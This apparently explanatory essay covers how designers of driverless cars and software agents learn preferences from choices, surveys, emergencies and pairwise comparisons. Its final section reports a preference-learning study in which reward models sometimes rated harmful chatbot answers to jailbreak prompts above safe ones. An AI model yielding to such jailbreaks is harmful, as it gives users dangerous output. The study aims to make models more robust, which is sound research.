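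Speed may be a partial exception, since Peng's participants were more comfortable when the car's speed was close to their own driving speed. So a user's habits may be a reasonable starting point for speed on a familiar road, as long as the car then adjusts to how the user rates the ride.

Copying human drivers makes least sense in an emergency, when their actions depend on their reactions and skill as well as their wishes. A driver who brakes too late to avoid a child, for example, hasn't revealed a preference for hitting the child. At the braking rates estimated in *Autonomes Fahren*, an automated car travelling at 50 km/h would need 19 metres to stop if it copied an average driver and 14 metres if it used its own brakes fully.

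### Past choices and written instructions

Users usually tell software agents what they want in words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Ellis and Huang (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent might buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out had they thought of it. Ellis and Huang tested whether an agent can learn more from a person's past choices than from written instructions.

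The researchers recruited US adults online between February and April 2026 and analyzed results from 267 of them. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. In some pairs one lottery was clearly better, while other pairs were close or tested for inconsistent attitudes to risk. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them, while they could still see their earlier choices. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

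Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. One received a participant's first 13 choices, and the other received their written instructions. Each participant's bonus came from one lottery, which either the participant or one of the agents had chosen, so everyone had a financial reason to choose carefully and write useful instructions.

| Information given to the agent | Later choices predicted correctly |
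|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between 74% and 71% was statistically significant but small, at 0.4 of a choice out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person got 65% right, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions six. An agent given only two choices did as well as one given the instructions, if the two came from the close pairs or the pairs that tested for inconsistency. Easy choices revealed less because nearly everyone makes them the same way.

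People apparently had trouble putting their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, which were about as useful as the choices themselves. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the choices were again more useful than people's instructions, but the instructions GPT wrote were no better than people's.

The difficulty was greatest for people whose choices broke the standard economic theory of risk. To use invented prizes, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair only divides each chance of winning by four, so the theory predicts the same preference in both. Each additional inconsistency of this general kind lowered accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices.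 People who especially value certainty may show it in their choices without thinking to write it down.

Choices gave better predictions than instructions for 46% of participants, instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Before making the final choices, participants had to pick one agent to act for them. Among those for whom the agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one, which was not significantly more than chance. A developer who lets users decide how to communicate their preferences can't assume that they will pick the method that serves them best.

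But lotteries are very different from emergencies. Participants knew the odds, had time to think and put nobody else at risk. The later choices also closely resembled the earlier ones. The experiment doesn't show that two choices about routine braking would predict what a passenger wants when a pedestrian steps into the road.

### The gap between imagined and real choices

Participants in the lottery experiment could win real money, while most surveys about driverless cars ask people to imagine the consequences. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies that compared imagined choices with more realistic ones. Nearly twice as many studies found a significant bias as found a negligible one. Almost all of the transport studies found some bias, but most of the health studies found little or none, perhaps because patients and doctors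 take such questions seriously.

People usually exaggerate how much they would pay for something they want. Reviews of surveys that ask people directly to value something have found that they overstate the amount by a factor of 1.2 to 3.1. In a study of donations to restore land after a wildfire, three times as many people agreed to give when the payment was imaginary as when it was real.

When asked about hypothetical trips, people more often understate than overstate the value they place on travel time. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues, the price participants put on avoiding a wait was only 70% as high when the wait was imagined as when it was real. Similarly, Kang and Camerer found that people paid more to avoid eating an unpleasant food when they might actually have to eat it. The likely cause is that people in a calm state underestimate how strongly they will feel in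 an unpleasant one, which psychologists call a hot-cold empathy gap.

Holt and Laury found a related gap in attitudes to risk. They multiplied the payoffs in their price list by 20 or more, which raised the top prize from a few dollars to at least $77. People became much more cautious when the larger sums were real, but their choices hardly changed when the sums were imaginary. A software agent that learned its user's attitude to risk from choices about imaginary money could therefore take risks with the user's savings that the user would refuse to take.

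The direction of bias in a survey about emergency braking is hard to predict because people may misjudge two unpleasant experiences. Someone answering calmly at home may underestimate how bad a hard stop feels and so accept harder braking than they would in the car. The same person may also underestimate the fear of hitting a pedestrian and so accept too little braking. No standard correction factor can correct both errors.

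Haghani and colleagues found that many survey studies overestimated how many people would buy something, or the total they would pay, but correctly estimated how they would trade one feature against another. A survey might therefore give a fair idea of how many extra minutes passengers would accept for gentler braking, but greatly overstate how many would ride in the car at all.

In the second part of the review, Haghani and colleagues examined ten kinds of remedy, which researchers had tested in 56 studies. The table shows five of the ten kinds.

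| Remedy | What researchers do | Results in choice experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Warn people about the bias before they answer | Often lowers stated payments, with mixed results against real choices |
| Solemn oath | Ask people to swear to answer honestly | Stated payments unchanged in three of four studies |
| Repeated opt-out reminder | Remind people at every choice that they can reject all the options | Reduced or removed the bias in a study of novel foods |
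| Time to think | Let people consider the options, for example overnight | Lowered stated payments by up to about 40%, but made answers less accurate in a study of cash payments for hygiene |
| Pivoting | Build the options around something the person has really experienced | Matched the real value of travel time in a study of commuters |

About half of these studies checked only whether a remedy changed people's answers, without comparing those answers to real choices. Without that comparison, a drop in the amount people say they would pay could be a corrected exaggeration or a new error. Haghani and colleagues conclude that no single remedy works everywhere and that researchers should choose one to suit the likely cause of the bias.

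An oath may help when people want to look generous, but it can't help when they don't know how a hard stop feels. Pivoting seems more promising for surveys about braking. Researchers could give people a ride, then ask about stops somewhat harder or gentler than the one they just felt. To measure the bias, Haghani and colleagues suggest surveying people immediately after a ride in an automated vehicle and comparing their answers with those of people who had not ridden.

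### Signals from systems in use

Once a system is in public use, its users make real choices. Passengers in a self-driving car can ask it to pull over, rate the trip, complain or never ride again. Users of a software agent can approve, correct, reject or undo what it does. These signals are easy to collect and come from real use, but most can be interpreted in several ways.

An intervention shows that somebody wanted the system to behave differently at that moment, but not what the system would have done next. If a safety driver brakes for a pedestrian, nobody learns whether the car was about to brake anyway. A designer learns even less from the absence of an intervention, especially in an emergency. A car braking from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² stops in 1.7 seconds, so a passenger has hardly any time to object.

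Ratings can rise and complaints can fall because unhappy users leave. Suppose 30 of a service's first 100 riders dislike its braking, and 24 of those 30 stop using it. Only six of the remaining 76 riders dislike the braking, so the share of dissatisfied riders has fallen from 30% to about 8%, even though neither the car nor anyone's opinion has changed. A company that set a comfort threshold from its current riders' ratings would wrongly conclude that the public had grown used to hard braking.

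An approval rate alone can't show why users approve an agent's actions. A user who approves 80% of an agent's requests in the first week and 98% in the tenth may have become more comfortable for good reason, because the agent has improved or the user has learned to give it clearer tasks. The user may also have stopped reading the requests. If 2% of the requests are mistaken, a user who checks them all will approve 98%, only two percentage points less than a user who checks none.

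A developer could tell these two users apart by occasionally inserting a harmless request that the user has clearly ruled out, such as a dinner booking at a restaurant they dislike. Only the careful user would reject it. The developer would need the user's consent beforehand, and would have to cancel any approved test request before it took effect. Measuring how long users spend reading requests would be less intrusive, but an experienced user can also judge a familiar request quickly.

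Even attentive users may come to like something because they chose it. Haghani and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated several goods, chose between two they liked almost equally, and then rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before. Other research suggests that even an arbitrary first choice can influence later ones, which makes a person's preferences look more stable than they are. An agent's early suggestions could shape its user's approvals in the same way, and the developer might mistake those approvals for preferences the user already had.

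Experience can also change preferences in ways surveys fail to predict. Araña and León used a choice experiment to forecast how consumers would respond to companies' social responsibility. The forecasts were very accurate at first, but market shares later followed patterns that the survey data couldn't reproduce. A comfort threshold measured on a passenger's first ride may also be wrong by the fiftieth, so a company needs to keep measuring after launch. To separate comfort from habit, it could periodically offer experienced passengers a gentler ride at no extra cost and see how many switch.

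### People who make no observable choice

All of these signals come from users. Pedestrians at a crossing can't rate the car, cancel the trip or switch to a competitor, so the company's records contain none of their choices. The motorcyclists who ran into Zoox's test vehicles appeared in its recall documents only after the braking had harmed them.

Pedestrians' responses to cars are easy to misread. Suppose a company tries having its cars approach crossings faster. Passengers give higher ratings because trips are shorter, and pedestrians wait at the kerb because the cars look less likely to stop. The company's data would show happier customers and fewer interruptions. The data wouldn't distinguish pedestrians who wait out of fear from those who are happy to let the car go first, and wouldn't include an elderly person who now avoids the street.

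Starr distinguished voluntary risks from involuntary ones. Choosing to ski is at least some evidence that the skier accepts the danger. The number of pedestrians killed by cars shows how much danger others have imposed on them, not how much they accept.

Users may also give bystanders less weight in real choices than they say bystanders deserve. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people could keep money by letting another person receive electric shocks. People kept more when the money and shocks were real than when they were imaginary. The gap narrowed when the imaginary version gave more detail, so a sparse description may explain part of it. In an experiment by Teper and colleagues, people cheated less on a math task than they had predicted, so real temptation doesn't always make behavior worse.

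If the result with the shocks also holds for driving, though, relying on revealed preferences would disadvantage pedestrians in two ways. The data would leave out their own wishes, and passengers' choices would show less concern for pedestrians than passengers express in surveys.

### Which evidence should prevail

A real choice is strong evidence of a preference when the person understood the options, could have chosen differently and bore the consequences. A passenger who has tried two driving styles and keeps choosing the gentler one, although it takes longer, meets all three conditions. On matters of routine comfort, a designer should generally trust that passenger's choices over an earlier survey answer.

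Much of the other behavioral evidence fails at least one condition. The people in Starr's statistics often had no safer alternative. A user who approves requests without reading them doesn't know what the options are, and a passenger who picks a faster approach to a crossing puts most of the danger on the pedestrian. The students' own driving in the simulator fails for another reason, since it doesn't show how they would choose to be driven.

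What people say after careful thought should sometimes overrule what they do. Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to spend no more than $200 a month, then approves purchases beyond that limit late at night. Ellis and Huang note that stated and revealed preferences may differ because of present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate rewards, and that the person's true preference may then be unclear. If the user set the limit as protection against late-night impulses, an agent that treats each approval as a new preference defeats the limit's purpose. It would be better for the agent to keep the limit until the user changes it deliberately, perhaps after a day's delay.

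In the lottery experiment, neither past choices nor instructions were a reliable guide when the two conflicted. The agent given choices and the agent given instructions disagreed on about 25 of every 100 predictions. Each lottery pair had only two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. The agent given choices was three percentage points more accurate overall, which means it was right in about 14 of those 25 cases and the other agent in about 11. Always trusting past choices would therefore have been wrong in nearly half of the conflicts.

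An agent that has time can deal with this by asking. If a traveller's instructions point to the cheap flight but their past bookings point to the direct one, a short question is much less trouble than a nonrefundable mistake. If the agent doesn't ask, the outcome may depend on which language model the developer used. When Ellis and Huang gave agents both kinds of information and the two conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time.

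There is no time to ask a passenger anything in the two seconds before a car reaches a pedestrian, and few passengers will have been through enough emergencies for their past choices to show what they prefer. Designers therefore have to rely mainly on what people say beforehand, preferably people who have recently felt a hard stop. Pedestrians are never offered a choice about the risk, even in routine situations, so designers can find out what risk they accept only by asking them.

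## Learning in advance what people will want in an emergency

Someone answering a survey about emergency braking has to predict what a frightened passenger will want, and can be wrong even about what they themselves would want. The same problem arises with software agents. Suppose a user tells an agent never to move her money without asking, and a thief starts emptying her account while she is asleep on a flight. The agent has only the instruction she wrote when nothing was wrong.

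### Calm people predicting frightened ones

*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) uses the term "cold-hot empathy gap" for a calm person's failure to foresee the effect of strong feelings. It uses "hot-cold gap" for the reverse, when someone with a strong feeling underestimates how differently they will see things once it passes.

In one experiment, participants could earn $5 by dancing to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience. Some had a real choice, while others in the same room only imagined having it. Everyone also guessed what a randomly chosen person facing the real choice would do.

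| | Imagined choice | Real choice |
|---|---|---|
| Would dance for $5 | 31% | 8% |
| Lowest price for dancing | $21 | $53 |
| Guess at the share of others who would dance for $5 | 36% | 31% |
| Guess at others' lowest price | $13 | $19 |

Nearly four times as many people were willing to dance when the choice was imaginary as when it was real. Those with a real choice reported thinking more about the audience's judgment, relative to the money, than those with an imaginary one. Hypothetical bias may explain part of the gap, since people facing an imaginary choice can say yes without having to dance.

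The guesses about other people matter to designers, whose work requires such guesses. People facing the real choice felt the embarrassment themselves but still expected 31% of others to dance.

Van Boven and colleagues argue that people make these guesses by imagining themselves in the other person's place. They asked people at a campus gym about three hikers lost without food or water. Of those who had just exercised, 88% thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, compared with 57% of those about to exercise.

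Too much experience can also mislead. People who copied out a joke five times found it less funny than people who copied it once, and they expected others to find it less funny when they first heard it. A test engineer who has sat through hundreds of hard stops might similarly underestimate how the first one feels to a passenger.

A related error is projection bias, which Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, define as assuming that current preferences will persist despite changes in health, emotions and understanding. The economists Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin modelled it in 2003 as a weighted average:

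predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

If α is 0, people predict their future wishes perfectly, and if it is 1, they assume that nothing will change. The same formula can illustrate a mistake about braking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passenger's limit is 2.5 m/s² on a calm trip and would be 8 m/s² with a child in the road. If α is 0.4, the passenger will predict an emergency limit of

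0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 5.8 m/s²

A car that kept to this limit would need about 17 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 12. If the child were 14 metres ahead, the car would hit the child at about 20 km/h.

A designer who knew α could work backwards from 5.8 to 8. But nobody has measured α for emergency braking, and it may differ between the jolt of a hard stop and the fear of hitting someone.

### How long medical wishes last

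Medicine has the longest record of asking people in advance what they would want. In an advance directive, a person states which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. Researchers have interviewed patients repeatedly to see whether these wishes last, and two reviews of this work appear to disagree.

In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues found 24 studies with usable figures. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Murali and colleagues reviewed 25 later studies covering 5,711 seriously ill patients. In ten of these, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences.

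Much of the disagreement probably comes from how changes were counted. Murali and colleagues classed patients as unstable if they changed their minds even once, and patients have more chances to do so in a study with more interviews. Suppose 15% of patients change their answer between any one interview and the next, regardless of whether they changed before. A study with two interviews would find that 15% had changed at least once, and a study with seven would find 62%. In the better studies in the review, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional interview. Murali and colleagues also used the highest estimate of change when a study gave several.

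It is more useful for a designer to know how well one answer predicts the next. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019) followed 104 people with advanced cancer. At the start, 53% preferred care to prolong life and 47% preferred care to keep them comfortable. A month later, 81% gave the same answer. Random answers would have matched about half the time, so the first answer was a good guide, though wrong for about one patient in five. Over up to three months, 32% changed their answer at least once. The changes had no consistent direction, so adjusting everyone's answer the same way could not have corrected for them.

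Some wishes are more stable than others. Auriemma and colleagues found that refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, frail older people rated the importance of six goals over about six months. Their rating of extending life was stable in 61% of cases, compared with at least 80% for each of the other five goals, such as comfort and independence. But most participants considered those five important throughout, so there was less disagreement about them to begin with. It may be easy to learn in advance that passengers want both safety and comfort, but much harder to learn which they will give up.

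These studies mostly compare one interview with another, so they probably make it look easier than it is to predict what people will want in an emergency. Childbirth lets researchers compare what women wanted beforehand with what they chose while in pain. *Exploring Women's Preferences for Labor Epidural Analgesia* found that women's preference before labor for an epidural, an injection that numbs the lower body, did not predict whether they had one, although earlier research had found that it did. A mismatch is hard to interpret, because a woman who wanted an epidural may have gone without one because labor was too quick.

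Another person's guess about what someone will want in an emergency can't replace that person's own answer. *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness*, a 2026 review, describes research in which people with dementia and their carers agreed more about present care than about care in imagined future situations. Those carers knew the person well, and a car's designer, who has never met the passenger, has less to go on.

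Murali and colleagues conclude that doctors should prepare patients and families to make decisions when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded earlier. That advice suits emergencies that last hours and can suit ones that last minutes, such as when a taxi is stranded, but it can't help when a car must brake within a second.

### What people do when the emergency arrives

*Do you trust me?* (2023) tested whether drivers would interrupt a car that was avoiding an obstacle. Thirty-six people sat behind the wheel of a Ford that seemed to drive itself, but an experimenter in the back controlled it. After about two hours on public roads, they moved to a test track, where the car followed another vehicle at 45 mph (72 km/h). The vehicle in front swerved or braked to reveal a cardboard box in the lane. If it swerved, the Ford braked to a stop about 9 metres short of the box, and if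 it braked, the Ford swerved around the box. The planned braking rate was about 2.9 m/s², but the actual peak averaged about 4.3 m/s².

Of the 34 drivers with usable video, 11 reached for the steering wheel, but only two took over, both safely. The driver who interrupted the braking steered around the box, as the vehicle in front had done.

The conclusion that most drivers trusted the car is an inference, since nobody asked them. They knew that the experimenter behind them had a second set of controls, 12 were looking away from the road just before the manoeuvre began, and some may have been too surprised to do anything. With so few drivers, the true rate of intervention could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

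Simulator studies have found more interventions. Becker and colleagues, cited in the study, tested situations much more urgent than the one with the box. When the car braked hard for another vehicle cutting in, 16% to 26% of drivers intervened, which could lead to collisions. In a study by Karakaya and Bengler, more than half of drivers intervened while the car was bringing itself to a safe state. Letting a frightened driver always override the car may therefore turn a successful manoeuvre into a crash, but drivers cannot correct the car's mistakes if they can never override it.

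People who do take control may do it badly. Loughborough University's *Researchers use virtual reality to understand how people respond* also describes a driving-simulator study in which 87 participants read, ate, played games or watched films until the car asked them to drive. Safety Management's *A visit to the Transport Safety Research Centre* reports that almost all of them failed to check their mirrors first, and that many who had been watching a film left it playing as they drove. This shows what drivers do with little warning, but it is hardly evidence of what they would want.

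A Loughborough University study used virtual reality to put 91 people, ten of them children, in a simulated self-driving taxi. Participants faced a fire, a flood, a collision, a sick fellow passenger, a pedestrian trying to get in, and the taxi getting lost. Britain's Department for Transport funded the study and published the report, *Performing tasks in automated passenger services during emergencies* (2025).

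Some people froze. Clare Mutzenich, who directed the project, argues in Research Live's *We would have missed so much* that such hesitation is useful data, which people may not remember or mention afterwards. Researchers who only ask people what they would do may never learn that they might freeze, and a taxi that waits for a frozen passenger to press a button may wait too long.

Passengers also needed different kinds of help. According to Tech Briefs' *Rethinking Passenger Safety in Driverless Taxis*, visually impaired people needed clear audio guidance, and people with hearing impairments needed captions and visual prompts. Neurodivergent participants found it hard to think clearly and needed calm, structured instructions. Above all, people wanted to be able to contact a human. A taxi company can learn about most of these needs in advance, even if it can't predict whether a particular passenger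 will want to leave the car.

People may also follow a machine they have good reason to doubt. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had 26 people follow a robot to a meeting room. The robot guided half of them badly on the way. The team then set off a fire alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in.

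That experiment is a decade old, and people's experience of robots has changed since then. The participants may also have assumed that researchers wouldn't let them come to harm. But the result is a reason not to treat obedience in an emergency as approval, because someone who follows a robot through smoke may have no better idea of what to do.

### Rehearsing the emergency

The most direct remedy for an empathy gap is to put people in something close to the emergency before asking them what they want. *The dissolution of temporal distance increases risk-taking* recommends testing behavior directly when it depends on a particular mixture of emotions. A researcher could randomly assign half the volunteers to ride through a simulated near miss, then ask everyone how hard the car should brake. The difference between the two halves would show how much the experience changes people's answers.

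However, a simulation works only if people take it seriously. In a doctoral thesis on virtual fires, Arias found that visual realism alone doesn't make participants treat a fire as a threat, and that the social norms of the physical world may not carry over to the virtual one. In earlier on-screen simulations by Robinette and colleagues, a robot's mistakes made people less willing to follow it, but in the smoky building, to the researchers' surprise, its mistakes made no difference.

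Simulations can also leave people out. Loughborough's headsets were difficult to wear with some religious headwear and gave some participants motion sickness. People who feel sick in a headset may also suffer most in a hard stop, so excluding them could make the public seem more tolerant than it is.

### Reviewing it afterwards

A company can instead ask passengers about a real event after it is over. Passengers then don't have to imagine how it felt, and nobody has to stage a dangerous situation. But their answers come too late to change how that event was handled, and they may depend on what the company tells them.

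In Brandebusemeyer, Ihme and Bosch's *Travelers' information need in automated vehicles*, 37 passengers rode in a car they believed was driving itself. The car stopped abruptly in a parking lot for a minute. Nineteen passengers saw an error notice followed by an explanation that the car was synchronizing its GPS data, and the other 18 saw only the notice.

Among the 30 passengers with usable ratings, well-being fell during the stop and only partly recovered afterwards. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but in a questionnaire after the drive, passengers who had seen the explanation reported feeling less insecure during the stop. One group included ten women and the other only one, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference.

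The explanation was also untrue, because the researchers had planned the stop. So a company could make customers feel better about bad braking by giving them a plausible but false explanation. To review the braking fairly, passengers would need an accurate account of what the car detected and what else it could have done.

Passengers also need to know what the odds were when the car braked, because they will naturally judge a stop by how it turned out. Suppose a car brakes hard whenever there is a 10% chance that a child is about to run out from behind a parked van. In 100 such stops, about 90 passengers will see no child and may complain. If the company softens the braking in response, the car may hit some of the ten or so children who do run out.

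### Asking a community in advance

Since 1996, a US regulation, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed researchers to test some emergency treatments without the patient's consent. A person whose heart has stopped, for example, can't agree to join a trial, and the treatment may have to start before anyone can find a relative.

The rule applies only when the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research offers the patient a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also have no reasonable way to identify participants in advance and no practical way to do the study with consent.

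The ethics board that approves the trial has further duties to the public:

- Before the trial, it must ensure that someone consults representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come.
- Researchers must publicly disclose their plans, the risks and the expected benefits before they start.
- Afterwards, they must disclose the results and the demographic characteristics of the people they studied.

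If there is time, researchers must try to reach the patient's legal representative for consent or, failing that, give a family member the chance to object. They must also tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as they can and let the patient leave it. An independent committee monitors the data.

The community can't veto a trial, although people sometimes describe this process as community consent. Anyone who never heard about the consultation also hasn't agreed to the trial. The ethics board has to consider what people say, but the rule doesn't specify how many people to consult or how much opposition should stop a trial. Critics object that public meetings attract few people, who may have little in common with the patients.

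Consultation also doesn't guarantee that a trial meets the rule's other conditions. In 2006, the bioethicists Kipnis, King and Nelson published an open letter about a trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute. Ambulance crews, who had no donated blood, gave it to injured patients, but some patients kept receiving it in hospital, where blood was available. The bioethicists argued that this part of the trial broke the rule because the hospital already had a satisfactory treatment.

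Still, consultation can reveal objections that researchers hadn't considered, and disclosure gives outsiders something to check. Some trials have also offered bracelets to people who want to opt out. A robotaxi company could use much of this procedure before introducing a new emergency-braking rule. It could consult people along its routes, publish the expected injuries and later publish the actual ones.

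The comparison fails when the person at risk is not the one who benefits. The medical rule allows research only if it might directly help the patient who bears the risk. A driver who runs into the back of a robotaxi bears a risk for a pedestrian's benefit, and can't opt out by wearing a bracelet.

### When the answers differ

Suppose a passenger says in a survey that a car should never brake harder than 4 m/s². Months later, a cyclist falls in front of the car and the passenger screams at it to stop. The car brakes at 8 m/s² and misses the cyclist. The next day, the passenger complains of a sore neck.

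When answering the survey, the passenger had time to think about everyone involved, including the driver behind. Fear narrows attention, as Van Boven and colleagues explain, so a screaming passenger is unlikely to have checked for a motorcycle. A limit agreed on in advance is also easier for others to know about and inspect. But this passenger had probably never felt a hard stop or seen a cyclist fall in front of the car.

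The person who screamed knew what was at stake. For a similar reason, a patient's present wish generally takes priority over an earlier one in medicine. An advance directive takes effect when a patient can no longer decide, and patients who can still decide may overrule it. The case for following the present wish is strongest when people understand their situation and bear the risk themselves, as when a passenger in a burning taxi demands to get out. It is weaker when a startled driver grabs the wheel and puts others in danger.

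The complaint is based on the most experience, because the passenger now knows how both the danger and the stop felt. But the cyclist is safe, and the passenger's fear has faded while their neck still hurts, so they may give the danger too little weight. Relying on what people say afterward also leaves out anyone who died.

A designer can use all of these answers. The sore neck is evidence of the harm a hard stop can do, and the scream is evidence of how much the passenger wanted to avoid hitting the cyclist. The company could describe what the car knew at the time and ask the passenger what the car should do in the next such case, when the outcome is still uncertain. The passenger would again be answering calmly, but now with some experience of an emergency.

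The agent guarding the sleeping traveller's account has an option that a car lacks. If her bank allows it, the agent can freeze outgoing payments without moving any money, then, when she wakes up, ask her what to do. The freeze might block her hotel payment, but she can lift it when she lands.

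## Learning situation-dependent thresholds from feedback

A driverless car meets more combinations of speed, distance and traffic than any survey can cover. Developers therefore use people's answers to train a model that predicts what those people would want in situations they have never judged. Many of these models learn from comparisons, in which a person says which of two stops was better. This avoids relying on rating numbers, which people use differently. Software agents can learn in the same way, and in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, past choices were a slightly better guide than written instructions.

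### From comparisons to scores

The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every option a score u. The probability that someone prefers option a to option b is

P(a over b) = eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eᵘ⁽ᵇ⁾)

Options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that leads by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 points wins 95%.

A computer fits the scores by looking for the ones that make people's actual choices most probable. It does this by minimizing the loss

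L = −Σ log P(chosen option over rejected option)

where the sum covers all the comparisons. Suppose nine out of ten passengers prefer a gentle stop to a hard one. Equal scores give a loss of 6.9, and a 4-point lead for the gentle stop gives 4.2. The lowest possible loss, 3.3, comes from a lead of 2.2, which is the logarithm of the 9-to-1 odds.

If all ten passengers preferred the gentle stop, increasing its lead would always reduce the loss, so the fitting would never settle on a final score. Developers prevent this by adding a small penalty for large scores. The size of the lead then depends partly on the penalty, so it isn't a reliable measure of how strongly people feel.

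When scores are learned from comparisons, only the differences between them matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank five braking rates without showing whether passengers would accept any of them. To find a threshold, researchers also need a fixed point, such as a braking rate that passengers have separately judged barely acceptable.

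The model can take context into account if each score depends on the situation as well as the option. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, sets out this version:

P(a over b in context c) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(a, c) − u(b, c)])

Context affects which option people prefer only if it changes how much some feature of the options matters. Suppose the score for braking at a m/s² is −2a on a routine trip and 3 − 2a in an emergency. Every stop in the emergency gains 3 points, so the gap between any two stops stays the same. If the emergency score is +a instead, passengers will prefer the gentler stop on a routine trip and the harder one in an emergency. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) proposes asking people questions specifically about such changes, so that a robot can reuse the answers in other tasks.

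### When nobody records the situation

In an invented example, one stop in ten is an emergency. Gentle braking scores 1 in a routine stop and −100 in an emergency, while hard braking scores 0 in both.

| Rule | Routine (90%) | Emergency (10%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brake gently | 1 | −100 | −9.1 |
| Always brake hard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake hard only in emergencies | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

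If passengers always choose the option with the higher score, gentle braking wins 90% of the comparisons. A model will therefore rank it first if the data doesn't show which stops were emergencies, even though its average score is much lower than that of hard braking. If the data does record the situation, gentle braking wins every routine comparison and hard braking wins every emergency one. A car that brakes gently in routine stops and hard in emergencies does better than one that always brakes the same way.

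Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. With N options, the Borda count of option a is its average probability of winning:

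BC(a) = (1/N) Σ P(a over b)

The sum runs over all N options, including a itself, which counts as an even match. In the example, gentle braking has a Borda count of (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7 and hard braking has 0.3.

Comparisons record which option wins but not by how much. If gentle braking in an emergency scored −2 instead of −100, its average would be 0.7 and it really would be the better fixed rule. Passengers would make exactly the same choices in both cases, so comparisons alone can't distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that every method of learning from comparisons has this weakness when some of the context is hidden. Numerical ratings avoid it because a standard regression on them recovers the average score, but the ratings must mean the same thing from one person to the next.

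Hidden context does little harm if it adds the same kind of random variation to each option independently. The braking example is different because an emergency greatly changes the value of gentle braking but leaves the value of hard braking unchanged.

The ranking can also depend on which other options people compare. Suppose now that 40% of stops are emergencies, so gentle braking beats firm braking 60% of the time. A researcher then adds a third option, maximum braking, which passengers like least on routine trips. In emergencies, they prefer it to gentle braking but still like firm braking best. The Borda counts are now 0.57 for gentle braking, 0.63 for firm and 0.30 for maximum. Adding maximum braking has moved firm braking into first place, even though nobody prefers maximum to firm. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on modelling moral judgments about humanitarian aid, lists this dependence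 on irrelevant alternatives among the defects of Borda count.

As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, the theorem's match with Borda count is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give any option any score. Real models have limited data and have to generalize, so their rankings only approximate Borda count. Some results hold even with hidden context, because an option that beats another in every situation also has the higher Borda count.

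### Detecting hidden context

Developers can't record all the context that matters. A car's sensors may detect a child near the road, but not that the passenger is late for a funeral. If a developer pools everyone's answers, who gave each answer is also hidden context.

The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

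P(a over b) = Φ[(μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A large σ is a warning that the option's value depends on something missing from the data. The method also estimates r², the share of the variation in scores that the recorded features explain.

The team tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers. In half of the data, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one, but the model's input didn't include which half a comparison came from. With this version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but it fell to 0.53 for the mixture, which showed that the method had detected the missing information.

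The team then tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The two versions of the new method did worse, at 30.5% and 32.1%, when they ranked answers by average score. Ranking each answer by the bottom 1% of its range instead lowered the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary questions was about two percentage points lower than the ordinary model's.

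Similar caution would be a crude solution for braking. If a car learned that gentle braking was occasionally disastrous but couldn't tell when, it would brake hard on every trip. In the example, its average score would be 0, which is better than −9.1 but worse than the 0.9 a car could get if it recognized emergencies. The warning is most useful if it prompts developers to find out what is missing and record it.

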